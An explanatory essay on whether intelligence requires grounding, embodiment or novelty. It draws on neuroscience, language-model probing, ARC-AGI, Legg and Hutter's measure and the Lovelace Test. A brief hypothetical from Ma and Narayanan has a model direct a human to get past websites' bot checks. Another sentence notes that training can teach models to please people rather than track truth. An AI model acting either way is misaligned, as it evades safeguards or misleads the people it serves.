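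The two stores may also depend on each other. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* compared 33 stroke patients with 35 similar people, according to Scimex's *Language shapes how visual knowledge is stored in the brain*. Those with stronger connections between the language and visual regions were better at matching objects to their usual colours. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that even knowledge gained by looking relies partly on language.

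This evidence counts against a strict version of the grounding requirement, in which each word needs a link to the matching sense. It doesn't contradict Harnad's view that only some words need a direct link to perception, because blind people have many such links through touch, hearing and movement.

### Recognizing actions one has never performed

Some neuroscientists have argued that people understand what others are doing by unconsciously imitating it. On this theory, watching someone play a guitar activates the movements that the watcher would use to play one. Its supporters cite mirror neurons, brain cells in monkeys that respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform the same action.

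People born without arms can't inwardly imitate arm movements, because they have never made any. *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments with five people born without arms or with severely shortened ones. Despite some variation, these five perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as other people. They even shared a bias that researchers had taken as a sign of inner imitation. Observers tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it is, unless the position ahead would be awkward for a real arm.

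The same two researchers later qualified this result. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) added three participants and compared all eight with 27 people who had typical limbs. In one task, participants watched clips of an actress miming actions, and the researchers lengthened each clip step by step until the viewer recognized the action. The people without typical arms did no worse than the others, needing a median of 4.3 steps compared with 4.7.

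Another task showed only twelve moving dots at the actor's head and main joints. The seven participants with legs recognized a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the comparison group. They scored 18 on actions that didn't depend on the arms, while the comparison group scored 17. Having made a movement themselves apparently helps people recognize it when the view is poor.

The researchers doubt that people born without arms compensate by developing unusually good vision for actions, partly because some patients who lose the ability to act as adults still recognize actions normally. One man's recognition stayed intact over three years while a disease destroyed more and more of the brain regions that control movement. *Reflections on Gregory Hickok's The myth of mirror neurons* defends a real role for the motor system in interpreting actions, and the experiment with the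 dots supports that, but having a role does not make the motor system necessary. All of these people also had a loop of sensing and acting, since most could walk, and all could speak and watch what happened next.

### Thinking without being able to act

Locked-in syndrome takes away most of a person's ability to act. It is caused by damage to the brain stem, usually from a stroke, that paralyses nearly the whole body. *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* explains that this damage mostly spares the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain. Many patients can still blink and move their eyes up and down. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor with the syndrome, dictated a memoir by blinking his left eye when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right letter.

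*Locked‐in syndrome* (Hordila, García‐Bravo and colleagues, 2024) describes the syndrome as including preserved consciousness and cognitive abilities. If that is part of the definition, it can't also be evidence that thinking survives paralysis. The evidence has to come from what patients do, which is hard to test because standard tests of cognition require people to speak, point or at least blink. *The use of P300-based BCIs in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes how researchers have tried to overcome this problem with brain–computer interfaces, devices that turn brain signals into choices on a screen.

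*Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* tested one patient who had no reliable movement left. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. After learning that certain pairs of symbols went together, the patient also grouped symbols that were related only through those pairs, as healthy people do. The researchers called the result preliminary because it came from one person, and they said ALS may slow this kind of learning.

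A poor result would have been harder to interpret, because ALS can affect parts of the brain that have little to do with movement. A patient's cognitive deficits may therefore not result from being unable to move. *Screening for Cognitive Function in Complete Immobility Using Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that about half of people with ALS have cognitive deficits, mostly mild, and that between 5 and 15% develop a form of dementia.

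By 2008, completely locked-in patients, who cannot even control their eyes, had failed to learn to use brain–computer interfaces. That year the psychologists Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer suggested that the loss of movement might itself do harm, because goal-directed thinking might die out when nothing a person wants has any effect. This is a serious form of the claim that intelligence needs a loop between action and effect, because it requires the loop to keep running.

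In 2022, Ujwal Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues described a man with ALS who had lost control of his eyes but spelled out sentences through electrodes in his brain, at about one letter a minute. His requests included particular food and music. One such case can refute the claim that thought always stops when movement does, but it can't show how long thought would last in someone who never got the electrodes.

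All these patients had moved normally for years, so perhaps they had learned to think by acting. Children with spinal muscular atrophy are a better test of whether such learning is necessary. This inherited disease weakens the muscles early, and children with the more severe forms never walk. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with the disease in 2002 and found that their average intelligence was in the normal range. A child evidently doesn't need to crawl around and explore to develop normal intelligence. But these children could still look where they chose, and most could talk and use their hands a little.

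There is no case of a person who has never sensed or acted, and such a person couldn't show any intelligence. The human evidence therefore can't settle whether a mind could exist entirely without a loop of sensing and acting.

### What language models recover from text

A model trained only on text has never seen or touched anything. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether such models represent geography. They gave Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, the names of tens of thousands of places, recorded the network's activity as it processed each name, and fitted a simple formula to convert that activity into latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the formula accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in position among places around the world that they had not used in the fitting. It was much less accurate for locations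 within New York City.

The model had apparently built a rough map from sentences about which places are near which. One can object that the formula found the map and that the model may make little use of it. When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the fitting, accuracy fell but stayed better than chance. Their result shows that text contains a good deal of spatial information and that a network can extract it, but not how much the model uses that information to answer questions.

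In 2024, Raja Marjieh and colleagues ran a similar test for the senses. They asked several of OpenAI's GPT models to judge how alike two colours, musical notes, tastes, loudness levels, consonants or instrument sounds are, based on descriptions or codes in text. The models' judgements correlated with people's for all six. From the colour judgements, the researchers reconstructed the colour wheel, with orange next to red and far from green. From the pitch judgements, they recovered a spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, but this gave it no special advantage on colour.

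A few examples may connect such knowledge to a new setting. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick wrote out small grids in text and gave language models examples of what words such as "left" meant in them. The largest model could then use related words that the examples had not covered. This resembles Harnad's zebra example, except that the "world" was a grid of typed characters.

Qihui Xu and colleagues reported the limits in 2025. They had models from OpenAI and Google rate 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others covered how much people experience it through sight, touch or smell, or by moving body parts such as the hands and feet. The models agreed well with people on the first group, less well on the senses and worst on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual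 scales, a more encouraging result for grounding in images than Marjieh and colleagues found.

The blind participants in Kim and colleagues' study had a similar difficulty. They knew what they could infer and were least accurate about what people normally have to see to know. Xu and colleagues' results support the causal claim that a humanlike concept of a flower depends partly on having smelled and handled flowers. They don't show that a system without that concept lacks intelligence, just as being unable to see flowers doesn't make a botanist unintelligent. Xu and colleagues tested models from GPT-4's generation, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

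Models that take in images still made odd mistakes in early 2026. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a reader described a test by the economist Gary Smith, who asked chatbots to draw a possum and label parts of its body. They drew a decent possum but put the labels in the wrong places, so that "ear" might point to a foot. The reader thought this came from knowing text without knowing the world. Another reader replied that it was probably an engineering problem, because developers had often trained the visual parts of their systems separately and attached them afterwards. He added that programs built only to detect objects can find every cat in a photograph with high accuracy.

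The second reader has the stronger argument, at least about bodies. Neither a program that finds cats nor a chatbot has a body, so lacking a body can't explain why one succeeds and the other fails. Smith's test shows a fault in how some models connect words with pictures, which is a weakness in grounding.

Some information never gets into text. A contributor to the same discussion reported that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He explained this by saying that the models learn from written judgments, while judges often have decisive reasons that they don't write down. Having a body wouldn't remove this limit on learning from text, though listening to judges talk informally for a year might.

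### Whether thought needs senses at all

Experiments can show what particular people and machines manage without, but the philosopher David Chalmers has argued that thinking is possible in principle without any senses (*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, 2023). The medieval philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created floating in empty space, with no sensations, who would still know that he existed. Chalmers goes further and imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything. He argues that it could still think about logic and mathematics, and perhaps about itself.

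If a pure thinker is possible, senses are not part of what "thinking" means. A doubter can ask where such a being would get its first concepts. People who try to imagine one may be picturing an adult mathematician with her eyes shut, who learned to count with real objects. Chalmers's argument concerns only what is possible, so it leaves open whether any system could in practice learn to think without senses. He concludes that language models' lack of senses doesn't prove they can't think, but he doesn't claim his argument shows that they do.

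A pure thinker also couldn't think about any particular tree, since nothing would connect its thoughts to that tree. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière address this kind of connection in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish five things that people have called grounding and say the important one is reference, meaning whether something inside a system is about something in the world.

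Mollo and Millière argue that an internal state refers to trees if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about trees through some chain of causes, and carrying that information must be its function because of how the system came to be, much as a heart's function is to pump blood because of natural selection. Text provides a chain of causes, since the writers saw the trees. Training can provide the function if it strengthens whatever inside the model tracks the facts. They conclude that a model trained on text might refer to things in the world, and that cameras or a robot body would be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

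The function of a model's states depends on what training selects for. If people reward true answers, the states may acquire the function of tracking the truth, but if people reward answers that merely seem true to them, the function may be to please them. Probably both happen, and the first happens more often where somebody can check the answer.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, draw the same line for intelligence. By embodiment they mean presence in physical space, whereas the external reality that grounds a symbol may be digital. They take five published definitions of intelligence, including those of Wechsler and of Legg and Hutter, and argue that a system would satisfy all five if it had four properties:

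- motivation, which sets goals and measures progress towards them
- the ability to predict
- an understanding of cause and effect
- the ability to learn from experience

Some argue that prediction needs no grounding, because language models predict text extremely well from statistical patterns. Without grounding, though, a system knows only which symbols tend to follow which. It has no reason to prefer one state of affairs to another, so it can't have goals or learn to do better. To understand causes, it must act and observe the results in an environment with stable rules, but that environment can be software. Programs have become better than any human at chess and Go without a physical board.

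Ma and Narayanan illustrate this with an imaginary language model that uses the internet and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might charge for fixing other people's code or writing small programs, then do more of whatever paid best. A cooperative human moves the money and gets past the checks that websites use to block bots, but only on the model's instructions. Company directors also act through other people, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it, so a critic who said that the model is borrowing a body would be making the weaker objection. The greater weakness is that Ma and Narayanan assume the model would succeed if someone built it well enough, which is the point in dispute.

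Their two conclusions need different kinds of support. They can show that intelligence doesn't require a body by showing that the four properties suffice for intelligence and that something without a body could have them all. But to show that intelligence requires grounding, they must rule out any intelligent system that lacks it, which a list of sufficient properties can't do. They add that prediction alone satisfies none of their five definitions. This gives the second conclusion some support, but another definition might require less.

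It is also unclear how much grounding they require. At one point they say a system's rewards must be "grounded in real-world utility". Yet a Go program learns from the rules of Go, and winning a game against itself has no use in the real world. If a board stored in a computer's memory counts as an external reality, nearly every program that keeps score has grounding. If it doesn't, Go is a poor example of the kind of learning they think intelligence needs.

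Ma and Narayanan's disagreement with defenders of embodiment is partly about the word "embodiment". The model they imagine acts, observes the results and adjusts, so it has the loop that Brooks wanted, though in software, and Tan and Jaiswal would count a rich enough virtual environment as a form of embodiment. Their disagreement with enactivists is about more than the word. Ma and Narayanan describe survival as just a difficult, long-lasting goal, and suppose that an equally demanding goal in a digital environment would serve as well. An enactivist would answer that an organism's survival matters to the organism, whereas a person gave the program its goal of earning money. Ma and Narayanan accept this, and say that an uncaring program that does only what it is told could be intelligent if it achieves its goals. That is a reasonable way to use the word "intelligent", but they give enactivists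 no reason to adopt it.

They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a complex enough simulated world is hard to build. They also concede that a body may be the only workable way to get a feel for how physical things behave. Building robots may therefore be the best route to intelligence, even if intelligence doesn't require a body.

### Hawking, the alien and the brain in a vat

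In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, a reader quotes and criticizes their answer to the objection about bodies. Chen and his colleagues say that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and a brain in a vat intelligent too. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and was no less intelligent for it.

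The reader, Will Conner, objects that Hawking had a body and was a human being who used technology to pursue his own purposes. Doctors diagnosed Hawking's motor neurone disease when he was 21, so he had grown up with ordinary use of his limbs. His example refutes the claim that a being must currently be able to move well to be intelligent. It has little bearing on whether he needed a body to become a physicist, and none on whether he needed to be alive.

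The alien seems a better example, since it may never have had a body. But if a radio signal arrived with a proof of an unsolved theorem, most listeners would call the sender intelligent and also assume that it had a body. Their reaction would show that they don't check for a body before crediting something with intelligence, but not what they would say if they learned there wasn't one. In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a reason for treating the alien and the chatbot differently. An alien, even one made of silicon, would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, while engineers built the chatbot. He regards that history as relevant evidence about what lies behind the clever behaviour. So even if the alien had no body, its presumed evolution would still be a reason to believe it was intelligent.

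A brain in a vat has a limited living body. If Cosmelli and Thompson are right about the equipment it would need, it may also have a substitute for the rest of a body. The example therefore shows at most that a brain does not have to be in a skull.

Conner also thinks Chen and colleagues have mistaken their opponents' reasons. He says people who require embodiment don't insist on a human body, and many of them call some molluscs intelligent. They require embodiment because they think general intelligence depends on getting feedback from an environment and adapting to it. Hawking and the brain in a responsive vat both had this loop of sensing and acting, and software agents have it too.

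Another reader, Daniel Story, finds that Chen and colleagues shift how they use their terms. They begin by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, an alien without a body might be intelligent but wouldn't have general intelligence by that definition. They could reply that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, or that moving one's limbs isn't a cognitive task.

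## What it means to say intelligence needs novelty

The claim that intelligence needs novelty can be about the problem or about the answer. Novelty of situation means coping with a problem for which one had no specific preparation, as when a plumber opens a wall, finds pipes laid out in a way he has never seen, and mends the leak by a method every plumber knows. A poet working at her usual desk shows novelty of product if she writes a poem unlike any other. People who say that computers never do anything new often don't specify which kind they mean, and a machine could manage either without the other.

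Psychologists who tie intelligence to novelty have mostly meant new situations. Legg and Hutter quote Rudolf Pintner, who defined intelligence as the ability to adapt adequately to "relatively new situations in life". The word "relatively" is needed because no situation is completely new to anyone. Even an unfamiliar house, for example, has running water. Any definition that requires novelty must therefore specify how new the situation has to be, and compared with what.

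### Replies and actions for every occasion

René Descartes gave the best-known early version of the claim that intelligence needs novelty in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He imagined machines that looked like people and copied their actions, and offered two tests for telling them from real people.

One of Descartes's tests was speech. He allowed that a machine might utter words, even ones that suited what someone did to it. It might ask what you wanted if you touched it in one place, and cry out that you were hurting it if you touched it in another. But he thought it would never arrange words in enough different ways to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, which even the dullest people can do.

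Descartes's other test was action. He argued that a machine might do some things better than we do, as a clock keeps better time, but would fail at others. Those failures would show that it worked by the arrangement of its parts and not by understanding. Reason, he wrote, is a universal instrument that can be used in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He concluded that no machine could in practice have enough of these arrangements to deal with everything that happens in life.

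This is a causal claim about what mechanisms can do, and its weak point is the premise that each action needs its own arrangement of parts. Turing explained that one digital computer, with enough storage and the right program, can imitate any machine that moves in steps between distinct states, which nobody who knew only clocks and fountains could have guessed. He wrote that the complaint that a machine lacks variety in its behaviour was "just a way of saying that it cannot have much storage capacity".

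Descartes could make a better objection, which is that somebody still has to write the programs, and no programmer can foresee every occasion. More storage wouldn't solve this problem, but a machine that learns might. His test of speech is also still a good one, since it is close to Turing's imitation game, in which the interrogator may bring up any subject.

### Success in every possible environment

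Legg and Hutter tried to put this flexibility into mathematics. They noticed that psychologists' definitions stress learning and adapting, which implies that the world contains surprises nobody could have anticipated. Their measure therefore covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and the agent has to discover for itself which one it is in:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

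The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program. Formally it is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1.
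- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets, so each extra bit of complexity halves its weight.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that keep the total reward within the limit.
- Σ is the instruction to add up the results, and Υ is the agent's intelligence.

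The extra weight for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts. Almost everyone who is asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, though Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Most people would call 10 the intelligent answer, and the weights favour agents that reason this way.

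A toy version with two environments shows how the sum works. In both, the agent presses a left or right button on each of ten turns and earns 0.1 for each correct press. In the "steady" environment, the right button is always correct. In the "alternating" one, the correct button switches every turn, starting with right. Suppose their shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long (real ones would be much longer), so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

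The learner in the table starts with the left button and changes buttons whenever a press earns nothing. After three failures in a row it drops that rule and works out the pattern.

| Agent | Steady | Alternating | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5/8 + 0.5/32 = 0.078 |
| Always alternates, starting with right | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.094 |
| Learns | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9/8 + 0.7/32 = 0.134 |
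| Always presses right | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0/8 + 0.5/32 = 0.141 |

The learner scores higher than the alternating agent without being perfect in either environment, but it loses to an agent that can only press right, because two environments are too few. Suppose there is a third, as simple as the steady one, in which the left button always gives the reward. The agent that presses right gets nothing there and stays at 0.141, while the learner gets the full reward and rises to 0.259. With infinitely many environments in the sum, no fixed habit scores well. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score by this measure because it could only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among countless others.

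Legg and Hutter admit that nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The choice of reference computer can also change which of two agents scores higher, though Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for very capable agents.

Their formula measures how intelligent something is, but sets no minimum score for counting as intelligent. Even the agent that presses buttons at random scores above zero. So the formula can't be used to show that a machine has no intelligence, only that it has less than something else. The formula also doesn't measure how an agent came to do well. If engineers built in the right responses to a great many environments, their machine would score as well as one that worked them out itself.

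### How quickly a system learns

François Chollet objected to this kind of omission in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that developers can make a program skilled at almost any single task by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019 after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. A teenager who becomes decent at the game in a few months has learned far more from each match.

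Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. His formula roughly divides the difficulty of generalizing to each task by the sum of the system's relevant built-in knowledge and its experience. Someone who learns to drive in ten lessons is more efficient in this sense than someone who needs a hundred, even if they end up driving equally well. The tasks should be new to the developers as well as to the system, since otherwise a developer could solve the problem in advance and the machine would only carry out the solution.

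He put this into practice with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, with every cell correct.

In one of the public puzzles, the grids show irregular green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. In the "after" grids, the black areas inside the loops have turned yellow and nothing else has changed. Without being told about loops or filling in, the solver has to work out that enclosed areas turn yellow, then find every enclosed area in a larger and messier grid.

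Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one is little help with the next. Chollet kept some puzzles secret to stop developers from preparing for them. He also tried to limit the knowledge a solver needs to what young children have: simple counting and geometry, and an understanding that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals. A solver doesn't need English or other facts about the world.

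These precautions have limits because the format is public. A developer can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train a system on them, which makes the secret ones less new than they look. Later versions were designed to address this and other weaknesses. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has more puzzles that combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people.

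Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet treats intelligence as a matter of degree. His definition becomes a requirement only if someone sets a minimum efficiency, and it gives no reason to think machines must fall below that minimum.

### New sentences and new explanations

Definitions that require a novel product tend to sound more absolute. A writer in Mind Matters, a news site that champions human exceptionalism, claimed that only humans can transform knowledge into something new, and concluded that it is a mistake to call language models intelligent in the way that human minds are.

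Novelty alone is easy to produce. Someone who picks twelve words at random from a dictionary will almost certainly get a string that nobody has ever written. A definition of intelligence that requires novelty therefore needs a further condition that excludes random output.

The linguist Noam Chomsky added appropriateness to novelty. He pointed out in the 1960s that most of what people say in ordinary conversation is new, in that they have never heard or said that exact sentence before. Nor does whatever is in front of them determine what they say. Someone looking at a painting might say that it clashes with the wallpaper, that it's hanging crooked, or something unrelated to it. Yet what people say usually makes sense in the circumstances, and others understand it at once. Chomsky called this the creative aspect of language use and credited Descartes with noticing it.

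Everyone has this kind of creativity, including a child asking for more jam, so a definition that requires it is probably not meant to reserve intelligence for geniuses. It is hard to test because, although a tester can check whether a sentence is new and makes sense, nobody has a way to check whether the speaker was free to say something else.

In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that real intelligence is demonstrated by ideas that are improbable but insightful, and by explanations of why things are as they are and could not be otherwise. The physicist David Deutsch makes the ability to create new explanations the only requirement. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that this ability separates people from other animals and from existing computers, and that an AGI would be a program that has it.

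Deutsch says a good explanation is hard to vary without spoiling it. His example is the seasons. A Greek myth put winter down to the grief of the goddess Demeter while her daughter was in the underworld. A different god with a different grievance would have explained winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis tilts, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for part of the year. If the tilt were different, the explanation would predict different seasons. It also implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter, a fact that would have refuted the myth.

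For Deutsch, an explanation can be new without being new to the world. He thinks children guess at what words mean and correct their guesses, so each child creates knowledge that other people already have. He also doesn't want to exclude machines. He holds that computers can in principle imitate any physical process, including those in brains, so an AGI must be possible, and in 2012 he blamed the lack of one on philosophers' failure to explain how creativity works. But he insists on asking where the knowledge in a machine's output came from. If the programmer worked out the explanation and the program only delivers it, the programmer created it.

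### New to whom

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) use this definition in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*. Boden also distinguished two kinds of novelty that others had treated as one. An idea has personal novelty if it is new to the one who thinks of it, and historical novelty if nobody has thought of it before.

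Historical novelty is a poor requirement for intelligence. Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus in the 1670s without knowing that Isaac Newton had done so a few years earlier. If Newton had never worked on calculus, Leibniz would have been the first to invent it, but he would not have been more intelligent. Whether an idea is historically new depends partly on what other people did, and intelligence is supposed to be a feature of the thinker. Personal novelty avoids this problem because it requires only that an idea be new to the person who has it. It also includes every historically new idea, since the first person in history to have an idea is also having it for the first time.

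Personal novelty is harder to verify in a machine that has learned from most of the text people have published. Franceschelli and Musolesi suggest counting a text as personally new to a model if it isn't in the training set. A close paraphrase would pass that check, so it also matters how much the text differs from the texts most similar to it. They also describe a kind of novelty that depends on the observer. A poem may seem new to its reader even though it is new to neither the machine nor the world.

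Boden also distinguished three kinds of creativity:

- combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a poet compares a marriage to a long car journey
- exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted style or set of rules, such as a new chess opening or another fugue
- transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that the old rules excluded, as when Arnold Schoenberg gave up writing music in a key

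A requirement of combinational creativity is modest. Requiring transformational creativity would exclude most composers, including some very good ones.

Franceschelli and Musolesi argued that language models could manage combinational or exploratory creativity at most, because developers had trained them to continue a text in the most likely way, and likely continuations resemble what people have already written. The argument is fair about style, and may explain why so much chatbot poetry is dull. It's less convincing about content, because the likeliest continuation of a half-finished correct proof may be the rest of the proof, even if nobody has written it. Franceschelli and Musolesi did expect that other training methods might overcome the limit, and developers have since come to rely heavily on rewarding models for correct solutions, however unlikely the wording.

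Their deeper objection is to how a model produces a text. They cite the philosopher Berys Gaut, who defines creativity as making original and valuable things with flair, which involves purpose, understanding, judgement and the ability to evaluate one's own work. On this view, a new and valuable poem doesn't show that its producer was creative, any more than a beautiful piece of driftwood shows that the sea was. The requirement is then really about purpose and understanding rather than novelty.

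### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to *originate* anything" and could do only what "we know how to order it to perform".

Lovelace allowed that the Engine could produce new things. In the same notes, she suggested that it might compose elaborate pieces of music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form. But she denied that the Engine would have originated these pieces, because all the ideas would have come from whoever wrote the instructions.

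Turing gave several replies, some stronger than others. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence the Engine could originate anything, but pointed out that this doesn't show it couldn't. The Engine was a universal machine, so if any digital computer can think for itself, the Engine could have imitated it, given enough storage and speed.

Turing answered the stronger claim, that a machine can never do anything really new, with the proverb that there is nothing new under the sun. He wrote that nobody can be certain his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or follow from well-known general principles. Anyone who says that a program's ideas really belong to its programmer therefore has to explain why a pupil's ideas don't really belong to the teacher, though Turing's reply doesn't show that machines originate anything.

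Turing thought it fairer to ask whether a machine can take us by surprise, and said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. He expected a critic to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, so the machine deserved no credit. He replied that surprise needs such an act whether it comes from a machine, a book or another person. That is true, but it doesn't answer the critic, because a roulette wheel can also surprise us without originating anything. Turing also wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its answers from those it had already given. Nobody would call that program creative, even though its answers were unpredictable.

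His better point was that knowing a set of facts doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from them, though people assume it does. The rules of chess fit on a page, but people have studied their consequences for centuries. A machine can therefore add something new by finding an unknown consequence of rules we supplied.

Turing's strongest reply to Lovelace was about machines that learn. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it would be strange to say that the machine does only what we know how to order it to do. Lovelace's sentence describes a programmer who writes every step, so it poorly describes engineers who train a model and then have to test it to find out what it can do.

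### The Lovelace Test

Turing's replies did not satisfy everyone. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, objected that the imitation game rewards programmers for tricking the judges. They proposed a test of origination, named after Lovelace, to replace his game. It concerns an artificial agent A, its human designer H and some output o. A passes if and only if:

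1. A produces o.
2. A did not produce o through a hardware fluke, but by processes that it can repeat.
3. H, or anyone with the same knowledge and resources as H, cannot explain how A produced o.

The output can be a story, a proof or a remark in conversation. In *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, Bringsjord tightens the last condition by requiring that H be unable to explain o by appeal to A's architecture, store of knowledge and core functions. H may freeze the machine, inspect its parts, and take a month or even a year or two.

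Bringsjord's examples show how much he counts as an explanation. He imagines that OTTER, a program that searches for proofs, settles a question mathematicians have been unable to answer for decades. The proof would be historically new, and newspapers would call the machine brilliant, but OTTER would fail his test because its designer could explain the proof from the axioms someone typed in, the search method and the rules of inference.

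BRUTUS, a storytelling program he built with Ferrucci, also fails. It could write "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns", but only because Ferrucci had put "bleeding" on a list of bizarre modifiers and written a grammar for bizarre comparisons. The verdict seems right here, because we can see exactly which parts of the sentence came from a person.

Popular accounts sometimes change the test. Vice describes it as requiring an output that the machine "was not engineered to produce". This makes little difference for BRUTUS, but it makes the test nearly useless for a language model. Engineers built the model to write text of every kind, so one could say they engineered it to produce every poem it writes or no poem in particular.

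### Whether a language model passes, and whether a person would

Suppose a language model writes a good sonnet. It has produced an output without a hardware fault and can write more sonnets in the same way, so it meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the last depends on what counts as explaining the output.

In one sense, the model's makers can explain everything it writes. They have every number in the network, and they can record each of the billions of multiplications behind each word, along with any random numbers used to choose between likely words. If such a record counts as an explanation, the sonnet fails the test, and so does any output of any computer program. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the criticism that the original Lovelace Test is unbeatable for roughly this reason. According to this criticism, anyone able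 to build the machine could explain its output given enough time, and could work out what data a learning system would need to produce that output.

But nobody can learn from reading billions of multiplications why the lighthouse became a widow in the ninth line. If an explanation has to tell a person that, the makers usually can't give one, so most of what a language model writes passes the test as its inventors worded it. The makers can sometimes explain a detail. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that one of their models, writing a rhyming couplet, had settled on possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the second line, and that suppressing the idea of a rabbit changed how the line ended. They said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

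Bringsjord's original scenario involves a stunning story, but the formal conditions don't require the output to be any good, so meeting them is not much of an achievement. A bad sonnet passes as easily as a good one. A network that reads handwriting might pass by mistaking a 7 for a 1, if it did so reliably and nobody could explain why.

Bringsjord addressed this problem in an interview in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020). He granted that neural networks are black boxes and that their makers could claim to meet the condition about explanation, though he thought the claim would be somewhat dishonest. He still denied that AlphaGo had passed when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move no expert expected. He said people know exactly what playing Go well consists of, and an algorithm for perfect play exists even if no computer is fast enough to run it, whereas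 nobody has an algorithm for writing like Flannery O'Connor. He said a machine would get his attention if it produced a novel of the right sort with no passages stored in advance.

This argument has some merit, because the rules of Go define winning, so a machine can search for it, while nothing comparable defines a good novel. But it adds a condition that the 2001 version lacks, that nobody has an algorithm for the task. A chatbot's short story meets that condition. The dispute then depends little on the designer's ignorance and mainly on whether the story is good enough and whether the model copied it, both of which people can investigate.

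The test also makes originality depend on what researchers can explain. If they learned by 2040 to explain every line that today's models write, a sonnet that passed in 2026 would then fail, even though neither the sonnet nor the model had changed.

The same reasoning applies to people, although the test strictly covers only artificial agents that have designers. Suppose neuroscience were complete, and H were replaced by a neuroscientist who knew everything about Emily Dickinson's brain and everything she ever read or heard. The neuroscientist could explain each of her poems by the structure of her brain, her memories and the way neurons work, which are close counterparts of architecture, stored knowledge and core functions, so Dickinson would fail the test. Hardly anyone would conclude that she had originated nothing, so an output can evidently be both original and explicable.

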